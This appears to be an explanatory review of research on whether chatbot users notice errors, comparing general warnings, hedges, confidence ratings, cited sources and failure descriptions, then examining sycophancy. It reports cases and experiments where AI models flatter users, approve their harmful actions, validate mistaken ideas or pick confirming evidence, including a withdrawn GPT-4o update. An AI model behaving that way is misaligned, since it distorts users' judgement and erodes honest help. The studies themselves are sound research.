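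The warning made people more doubtful of false answers without making them more doubtful of true ones. The effects were small, at roughly d = 0.2 for subtle falsehoods and 0.3 for blatant ones, or about one more false answer spotted out of 12. People still missed two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods. Participants who saw the warning clicked "dislike" on false answers more often than those who didn't, but "liked" and shared them about as much.

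The experiment's design also made the warning more likely to work. Nahar and colleagues asked everyone to rate the accuracy of each answer, which prompted them to consider whether it was wrong. Two-thirds of the answers were false ones that GPT-3.5 had been asked to make up. Someone planning a holiday with a chatbot isn't asked to rate each reply and sees far fewer made-up answers.

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement with Spearing and colleagues. A comparison between two groups of 100 people has only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.3. Spearing and colleagues could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Nahar and colleagues found.

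Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* describes a wider set of studies in which brief measures lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. That range is consistent with the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. But the measures included explanations of how AI works and prompts to think about accuracy, as well as reminders that AI makes errors, so the range can't show the effect of a one-line notice alone.

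### A notice on every answer can't show which one is wrong

Suppose a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and the same notice appears under all of them. Of the 100 answers with a notice, 20 are wrong, so the chance that any one of them is wrong is 20%, exactly what it was without the notice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general case:

odds of an error after seeing the notice = odds before × (share of wrong answers with the notice ÷ share of right answers with the notice)

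When the notice appears on every answer, right or wrong, seeing it doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong. If a selective notice appeared under 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, an answer with the notice would be wrong 65% of the time (15 in 23), and an answer without it only about 6% of the time. By checking the 23 answers with the notice, the user would have a chance to catch three-quarters of the errors.

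The permanent notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" doesn't give an error rate. It is true of a chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong and of one that gets every third answer wrong. According to NewKerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check until ChatGPT was provably more reliable than human experts in every field. The advice could therefore stay the same for years while the error rate falls.

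A permanent notice can tell newcomers that errors happen, though most Americans already expect them. It can also remind people to use what they know. This would explain why a warning that didn't single out any answer helped Nahar's participants tell true from false, since many people can reject neon green once they stop to think. It would also explain why the notice had no detectable effect on readers of the economics article, who might not have found the flaws even with more thought.

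A general notice can only make users who lack relevant knowledge warier of every answer, including the right ones. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat* discusses a similar notice on the chatbot HuggingChat, "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". Microsoft describes the notice as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but cautions that such measures can backfire and that developers should test them with their actual users. Respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked general warnings and reacted better to advice to check the results.

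Blanchard and colleagues also object that disclaimers don't specify which answers or kinds of content need checking. Their review concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. This conclusion is based on few studies, mainly the trials by Kıyak and Spearing and an experiment by Bo and colleagues. Bo's experiment tested three measures, including a disclaimer, which reduced overreliance in some settings but generally didn't help people rely on the right answers. The review leaves out the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which would have made the evidence look more mixed but less weak.

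The diagnosis trial supports Blanchard and colleagues' complaint that researchers rarely measure suspicion or checking directly. A student who kept the original answer may have weighed ChatGPT's argument and rejected it, or ignored it. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not. A gap this large would occur about 6% of the time if the warning had no effect, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the difference is real, the warning made some students think harder without changing their decision.

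### About half of users say hallucinations have lowered their trust

Users also learn about errors by encountering them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 German-speaking people in the winter of 2024–25 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), recruiting them through their university, LinkedIn and email. Among the 187 who used chatbots, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% had noticed one themselves. Hallucinations had not changed the trust of 49%, while 20% said they had lost a little trust and 31% said they had lost a lot.

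The 49% doesn't show that errors leave half of users' trust unchanged, because about 18% of users said they had never encountered a hallucination, another 14% weren't sure, and Ryser and colleagues don't give separate trust figures for those who had encountered one. Other respondents had little trust to lose, including one who had been "very skeptical from the beginning".

Some of the people who lost a lot of trust had known about hallucinations and grew more critical over time, including one who used to believe "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer everything correctly. Others apparently hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One respondent, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust". For these people, one example seems to have lowered their trust more than all the notices they had seen. Ryser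 and colleagues didn't compare trust across age groups or occupations, so we can't tell from the survey who was most likely to lose it.

Some respondents (11%) said they adjust their trust to the task. One relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases, but never for important or complex questions on unfamiliar subjects. Another trusted it "100%" when "it's ok to be wrong" and "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because a chatbot doesn't become more accurate when less depends on the answer. Errors do more harm when the stakes are higher, which is a good reason to check important answers first, but knowing the stakes doesn't help anyone tell which answers are false.

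In the same survey, 38% said they always check, 51% check selectively and 11% never check. Some who said they always check also admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

### People may be able to check without distrust

Pyae (2026) argues in *Verification Without Distrust* that checking a chatbot's answers can become a routine like proofreading, which people do even when they think well of the writer, because users can rephrase the question, ask for changes or look something up within seconds. Older research on trust in automation mostly studied people who had to accept or override a single recommendation, often with no means of checking it. If Pyae is right, a warning could do some good without lowering trust.

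Pyae surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. Two-thirds agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. The two responses were almost uncorrelated (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1), so people who trusted chatbots more reported checking about as much as people who trusted them less. One respondent wrote that they usually trust the replies when the chatbot has all the necessary data, but added, "i always check the response". Many also said they always verify certain types of content, including facts (68%) and numbers (52%).

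The near-zero correlation may understate the link between trust and checking. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04), which is compatible with a modest tendency for trusting users to check less. Pyae also measured trust and checking with only one question each, and the noise this adds pulls correlations towards zero. If real differences between people accounted for 60% of the variation in each answer, a true correlation of −0.20 would appear as −0.12.

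The participants were mostly young students in technical subjects, and their checking was self-reported. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey with a contrasting result, in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking.

A larger problem is that Pyae compared people with one another, while the older theory is also about how one person treats different answers. Suppose Ana generally trusts chatbots and Ben doesn't, but both check only the answers that look odd, about one in ten. They would check equally often despite their different levels of general trust, yet doubt about a particular answer would prompt every check. Some people do work this way, such as one of Ryser's respondents, who only checks answers that "seem wrong or unclear".

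Pyae's survey therefore shows that some people trust a chatbot and say they routinely check it, but it doesn't show that checking is independent of distrust. Spearing's experiments also suggest that lowering trust may not be enough to protect people from a false claim. A notice might do more good if it told users to do something specific, such as looking up any dose or deadline before acting on it. Users who did this routinely would check a wrong dose even if it looked normal. None of these trials tested such a notice. "Check important info" comes closest, but users still have to work out what is important and how to check it.

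## Do confidence ratings, sources or marked passages work better than a general warning?

Admissions of doubt, confidence ratings, links to sources and highlighted phrases can vary from one answer to the next, while a general warning stays the same. Each of these cues is useful if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than only raising or lowering their trust.

### Admitting doubt prompted people to check

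Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few of them could answer from memory. Most participants saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the replies were wrong. For one group, half of the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could use the internet.

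People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw none (75% against 81%) and got more questions right (73% against 64%). Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. A fourth group, who had no AI and mostly searched the web, got 74% right, so in this experiment the hedges only made up for the harm done by an unreliable AI.

The researchers had attached the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the replies, which could show them which ones were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones.

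An exploratory analysis split the results by whether the AI was right. The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly:

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

Impersonal and first-person hedges both helped people resist wrong replies, but also led some people to abandon right ones. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people reacted the same way, adding impersonal hedges regardless of whether a reply was right would lower the share of correct final answers from about 82% to 76%. First-person hedges would leave it at about 82%.

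First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.9 on a five-point scale, against 3.3 without hedges). A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to leave the hedges out.

The exact wording of a confidence statement matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time after "I'm completely sure it's". They did so 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's", though most speakers would treat these two phrases as the same claim.

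### A model's probabilities are a better guide than its tone

Hedges would do more good if they appeared mostly on wrong answers. One way to arrange this is to use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. Suppose a model gives option C in a multiple-choice question a probability of 46% and each of the other three a lower one. It will answer C, but the low figure suggests that C could easily be wrong. The user normally sees only the explanation, which may sound completely certain.

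*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with users' impressions. The 301 participants saw answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, but not the models' probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is again chance. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.6. Lead author Mark Steyvers called this difference the discrimination gap in a UC Irvine press release (2025) announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

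Steyvers also described a calibration gap. A confidence score is well calibrated if answers rated 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. People's estimates were further from the models' real accuracy than the models' probabilities were, mostly because people overestimated the models. The choice of questions may have widened this gap, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50 to 63% right, so a participant used to better answers would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions can't explain the discrimination gap, though, and neither can ignorance of the subject alone, since people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

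Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models write convincing explanations for doubtful answers because the people who rate replies during training tend to prefer detailed ones, and because a model that has already given an answer goes on to write text that fits it.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. They then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's probability, such as an unsure explanation with a low probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation built from existing responses, so nobody used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

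Matched wording didn't lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to give. Across these experiments, people who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. In the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could search the web, which probably explains why doubt was more useful there.

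Any such cue also depends on the model's probabilities being reasonably accurate. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026) argues that poor calibration underlies many failures that researchers usually study separately, from invented facts to stereotyped stories. Some of its examples come from GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, but poor calibration would affect any confidence rating, and a false answer is harder to catch with a high rating than with none.

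### Sources helped people discriminate, but few opened them

Many chatbots support their answers with explanations or links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Some of the chatbot's replies gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links or both.

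The table's last two columns show how many questions people would get right overall with a chatbot that is right 50% or 80% of the time. The 80% column assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy, Theta right 50% | Overall accuracy, Theta right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
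| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When Theta gave sources and an explanation together, participants accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither.

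Sources alone gave the best results at the accuracy used in the experiment. If the chatbot were right 80% of the time, sources with an explanation would do better, because the extra right answers people accepted would outnumber the extra wrong ones. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the chatbot is to tell which format is best.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it any easier to check. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. The others didn't seem to focus on answers they doubted, since people opened sources about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong and had provided sources, people who opened one still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of this difference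 may be because careful people are more likely to open sources.

Some participants treated the links themselves as a sign of quality. One wrote that answers with sources "were more credible", and 29 said they had rejected Theta's answer when it came without any. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but outside it chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims. Such links could raise users' trust without giving them better evidence.

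Contradictions inside an explanation also helped people notice some errors. Theta wrongly answered yes to the Brazil question, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. People agreed with these 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the wrong explanations that were consistent.

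The difference could partly come from the three questions concerned, because the researchers didn't add or remove contradictions. Seventy per cent is also a high rate of agreement with self-contradictory answers. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions, so that users don't have to spot them on their own.

### In a direct comparison, a reminder did better than highlighting

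Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three cues in one preregistered experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and then answered again. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw it with one change:

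- **Disclaimer.** Every piece of advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting.** Red or pink marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so people had to work it out.

The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Overreliance meant switching to advice that was no better, and underreliance meant ignoring advice that would have helped.

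| Cue | Logic questions | Jar estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Less overreliance and less underreliance | No clear improvement; people moved less towards the advice |
| Highlighting | Less overreliance; somewhat more underreliance, not statistically significant | Fewer people fully adopted good advice |
| Implicit answer | Less overreliance; somewhat more underreliance, not statistically significant | Less overreliance, but more people ignored good advice altogether |

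Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice, and only on the logic questions. It may have worked as a reminder, like the notice in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. People had already worked through the logic question and could reread it to test the advice, but they couldn't verify a jellybean count from a photograph in which most of the jellybeans were hidden.

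The disclaimer's success needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it rests on two questions per person and is one favourable result among many comparisons. No cue made final answers on the logic questions significantly more accurate than plain advice did. Overall, people got 36% of these questions right alone and 46% after the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day, and their participants saw it only four times.

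A more basic problem with highlighting is that the colours showed how predictable each word was, not how likely the claim was to be true. A model may assign a low probability to "large" only because "big" would have fitted equally well, and it may assign a high probability to a false date. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but the researchers didn't tell them how the system had calculated it.

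In some settings, people's confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, so asking users how sure they feel would be a poor way to test whether a cue had worked.

### People disagree about what "confidence" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of these cues. The project included interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 participants. Much of the work took place at Meta, which has its own chatbot, and four of the six authors list the company as an affiliation.

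All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence rating meant. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview.

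These readings lead to different behaviour. A user who thinks 85% is the chance that the answer is right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while one who thinks the chatbot has already verified the answer has no reason to check it. The interviewees were all under 30, so other age groups may interpret the figure differently.

In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People were more likely to search online or review the chatbot's sources.

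Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The conversation was about the care of a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot's reply was either right or wrong. One group saw the reply alone. The other groups each saw it with a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with wording that suggested high or low confidence. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the reply was right.

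High-confidence cues raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, although the cues were unrelated to whether the replies were correct. Correct replies scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the cues influenced people about as much as actual accuracy did. Many people missed serious mistakes in the wrong replies, which included advice to water a snake plant every day and a drug dose about three times the maximum in the correct reply.

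The confidence cues had a similar effect on right and wrong replies, so they shifted people's judgement without improving it. The cues weren't tied to whether a reply was right, so they couldn't help people tell right replies from wrong ones. A well-calibrated rating might do better, but the experiment didn't test one.

The type of display had little effect on trust. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it showed a confidence label or source icons than when it showed a percentage (d of about 0.13 to 0.16), and no display differed significantly from showing nothing. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages, which is another reason not to choose a display by asking people what they like.

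After people learned whether the reply was right, the type of cue no longer had a detectable effect on trust. They then trusted right replies far more than wrong ones (d = 1.9). Someone who knows the answer no longer needs a confidence label, but the cues may still help ordinary users, who rarely get the answer straight after reading the reply. The result does suggest that a confidence label won't protect a chatbot's reputation once users discover an error. Trust fell further when people had seen a high-confidence cue, partly because it had started higher. Warren and colleagues suggest that companies err on the side of understating confidence.

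Participants rated the medical replies less accurate than the gardening or physics replies and trusted them less, even after learning whether they were right. This could reflect sensible caution about health. But the experiment used only one medical question, and every version of the reply advised people to consult a professional, which may have prompted some of the doubt. Participants were cautious about right and wrong doses alike, so their caution didn't help them identify the dangerous one.

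The experiment measured people's impressions, not their decisions. Participants didn't have to act on the advice and couldn't open a source, so the experiment can't show how many people would have looked up the dose before taking the drug.

### Knowing where a system fails is more useful than knowing that it can

All of these cues appear in or beside the answer. Users can also learn in advance which kinds of answers tend to be wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately across three kinds of task.

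Cabrera and colleagues followed three principles when they wrote the descriptions. A description should be actionable, meaning that it helps people decide whether to rely on the AI and what to do instead if it is wrong. It should be simple enough to remember. It should also be significant, covering only the failures that are common or have the worst consequences. An invented example for a travel chatbot is "This chatbot often gives out-of-date opening hours for small museums. Check the museum's own website."

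Telling users which answers are most likely to be wrong works better than a general caution because they then know which ones to check. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and 12 of the wrong ones are among the 20 answers that mention opening hours. A user who checks only those 20 could catch 12 errors, while one who checks 20 answers at random would come across about four. The first user also has no reason to doubt the other 80 answers more than before, which limits underreliance.

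Specific knowledge also helps when a mistake looks plausible and the model's own confidence rating doesn't flag it. Someone who knows that chatbots are prone to errors about opening hours will check a museum's hours anyway and find the right answer on its website. Participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues did not have the right answers available.

It is less clear how well descriptions of an AI system's failures would work for chatbots. Cabrera's participants used AI systems for set tasks, where failures follow patterns that researchers can identify and describe briefly. People ask a general chatbot about almost anything, and an update can remove one weakness and introduce another, so someone would have to keep the descriptions current. A company would also have to publish where its product performs badly. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared how closely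 people examine chatbot answers on error-prone subjects and on safer ones.

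## Do users notice when a chatbot flatters them?

Users noticed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model for many of them. People complained publicly about its flattery, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. *Invisible Saboteurs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Presumably users had liked individual agreeable replies and objected only once the model agreed with them routinely.

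When OpenAI moved users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, some missed the older model's warmth. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* compared GPT-5 to a scientist and called GPT-4o "more friendly". Noshin and colleagues found similar feelings on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. About 10% of the discussion they collected was positive about agreeable replies and 9.5% was negative, although these are rough estimates based on word lists. A user who worked in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people how much courage it took to seek support. Others said its validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Another complained that GPT-4o had convinced people they were geniuses.

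The April update changed ChatGPT suddenly, so users could compare it with the version they remembered. Someone who asks one chatbot about one problem has nothing to compare its answer with.

### Flattering replies passed for objective ones

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and readers vote. The score was the share of replies that approved, excluding those that neither approved nor disapproved.

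The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On the advice requests, people approved 39% of the time and the models' average was 48 points higher. The researchers chose only Reddit posts where the poster had lost the vote, so people sided with the poster in none of these cases, while the models did in 51%. A model that answered at random would also have sided with the poster about half the time, so the Reddit figure alone can't show whether the models were flattering posters or judging poorly. The advice requests are better evidence that the models lean towards approval.

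Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the author of a Reddit post and read a reply that either backed them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

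The table shows how people who got the flattering replies differed from those who got the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

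These gaps combine the effects of flattery and criticism, since no group talked to a neutral chatbot. Some of the difference probably came from the critical chatbot talking people out of their first opinion. Cheng and colleagues note that a neutral version is hard to build because people often read neutral replies as approval.

In the live chat, people rated the flattering version 8% higher for competence and 9% higher for integrity, and they were 13% more willing to use it again. In a preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants who described the chatbots in their own words called the flattering one objective, fair or free of bias about as often as they did the critical one.

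The wording of the replies may help explain why users can miss flattery. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this behaviour "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship, but never said that the user was right.

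The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion in Stanford's article that users couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. Each participant used only one chatbot, and counting how often people volunteer words like "fair" doesn't test whether they can detect flattery. Still, in the experiment that varied the stated author, flattery had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

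In that experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had written all of them. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but there was no detectable difference in how far flattery swayed them. Lower trust didn't reliably protect readers in the experiments by Spearing and colleagues either. Cheng and colleagues also found that changing the tone from warm and human to neutral and machine-like had no detectable effect on how people judged the conflict. A company could therefore make its chatbot sound less gushing without reducing the influence of its flattery.

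Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them but don't know that this is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The experiments support his claim that flattery shifts people's judgement, but his claim that people don't notice the shift is an inference. The researchers identified the shift by comparing groups, and they don't report asking participants whether the chatbot had influenced them.

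### Students who knew about sycophancy still missed it

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning could compare two chatbots directly. They spent 10 to 15 minutes with each, trying to improve a faulty prediction program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same analysis of the student's mistaken ideas. One had instructions to validate those ideas, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

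Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement to the program with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet students didn't rate either chatbot as significantly more helpful, reliable or enjoyable. When an interviewer asked about differences, seven students described something close to sycophancy, five mentioned other differences, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and the other 12 had noticed none.

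The students sensed part of the difference. They rated the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and felt they had made more progress with it. But many credited or blamed their own prompting. One thought the session with the agreeing chatbot had gone badly because they had asked uninformed questions. Even a student who noticed that this chatbot "just validated my ideas" added that the prompts could have been the reason. This is a sensible guess, since a chatbot's answer does depend on the question, but it leads users to examine their own questions when the problem may be the chatbot.

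Knowing about the problem beforehand seems to have made little difference. Going by the participant numbers in the paper, four of the 12 students who recalled overly agreeable chatbots from everyday life recognised the behaviour in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. The groups are far too small for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the idea that people can know a limit exists and still not notice it when it matters.

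The students may also have been looking for the wrong sign. Some said they treat an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that an answer may be wrong, but in this experiment the chatbot that corrected mistakes was polite too. In one sample reply, it called the student's idea great before correcting it. The chatbots differed mainly in whether they pointed out the mistake, and a novice who doesn't know about a mistake can't easily tell that a reply failed to mention it.

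Correcting a user could also lower the chatbot's rating. One student insisted that a program wasn't overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to cope with new ones). The correcting chatbot rightly disagreed, but the student ignored its advice and later rated it as less reliable for disagreeing.

Some Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues went beyond comparing chatbots or checking for consistency and set traps. One user working on a start-up deliberately proposed flawed business ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported every one. Others pretended to be someone else.

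Proposing a bad idea on purpose is a good test for flattery, because the user already knows what an honest reply would be. Comparing chatbots is less reliable, because two models trained on similar human ratings may share a bias. Comparing versions from memory is even less reliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed versions after May, although OpenAI released and withdrew its most notorious update in April.

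Users who noticed the flattery reacted in different ways. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions or prompts meant to reduce it. One user recommended neutral questions, such as asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning that you felt ill after eating one. Another skipped the compliments and read only the rest, which saves time but doesn't reveal objections the chatbot left out. One user who had believed in a project largely because ChatGPT praised it lost all motivation after deciding that the praise meant nothing.

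### Selective evidence can mislead without any praise

A chatbot can also reinforce a mistake by choosing examples that fit what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied this with a guessing game. A chatbot showed players the sequence 2-4-6, and they tried to work out the rule behind it. The chatbot then showed another sequence that obeyed the rule, and players could revise their guess. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to think of something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last".

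To see how a careful player could go wrong, suppose there are 100 possible sequences of even numbers and 10 of them go up by two. Under the narrow rule, a sequence such as 8-10-12 has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing. Under the true rule its chance is 1 in 100. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of the narrow rule after the example = odds before × (1/10 ÷ 1/100) = odds before × 10

A player who was undecided between the two rules should now favour the narrow one by 10 to 1, and by 100 to 1 after a second such sequence. This reasoning is sound if the chatbot picks sequences without regard to the player's guess, because nine in ten sequences would break the narrow rule if that rule were wrong. But if the chatbot picks sequences to match the guess, the player grows more confident without learning anything.

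Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. When people reason correctly but receive evidence generated from their own guesses, each person becomes more certain, while the share who hold each guess stays the same on average. This happens even to people who aren't vain or biased, as long as they wrongly assume that the evidence is independent of their guesses.

In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1, which had different instructions in different groups. Of those who gave a final answer, these shares found the rule:

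| The chatbot's instructions | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Show sequences that contradict the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the player's thinking; nothing about sequences | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further guidance | 5.9% |

The default chatbot was about as unhelpful as the version told to confirm the player's guess, and it raised players' confidence by a similar amount. Explicit praise was no worse than the default. A user watching for compliments would have seen nothing suspicious in the sequence 8-10-12.

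The game is an extreme case, because success depends almost entirely on seeing a counterexample. More people dropped out when the sequences were random, but too few to explain the fivefold difference. The experiment had no group that played without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the default chatbot was worse than no help.

### Agreement earns trust when it seems sincere

People sometimes react badly to flattery. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two gradually adapted to the user's opinion and two kept a balanced view. In each pair, one was warm and enthusiastic and the other was detached.

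Adapting to the user's opinion raised trust in the detached chatbot and lowered it in the warm one. Sun and Wang attribute this to authenticity, because agreement made the detached chatbot seem more genuine and the warm one less so. Similarly, in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied the tone, flattery improved ratings of the chatbot's integrity less when the tone was warm. Users apparently become suspicious when a chatbot is both warm and agreeable, so sycophancy may be harder to notice when the tone is sober.

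Participants' comments in Sun and Wang's study mostly described the chatbot's agreement as confirmation of their opinions, not as manipulation. Users can easily notice that a chatbot agrees with them, but it is harder for them to tell that it would have agreed with the opposite opinion, because they never see that conversation.

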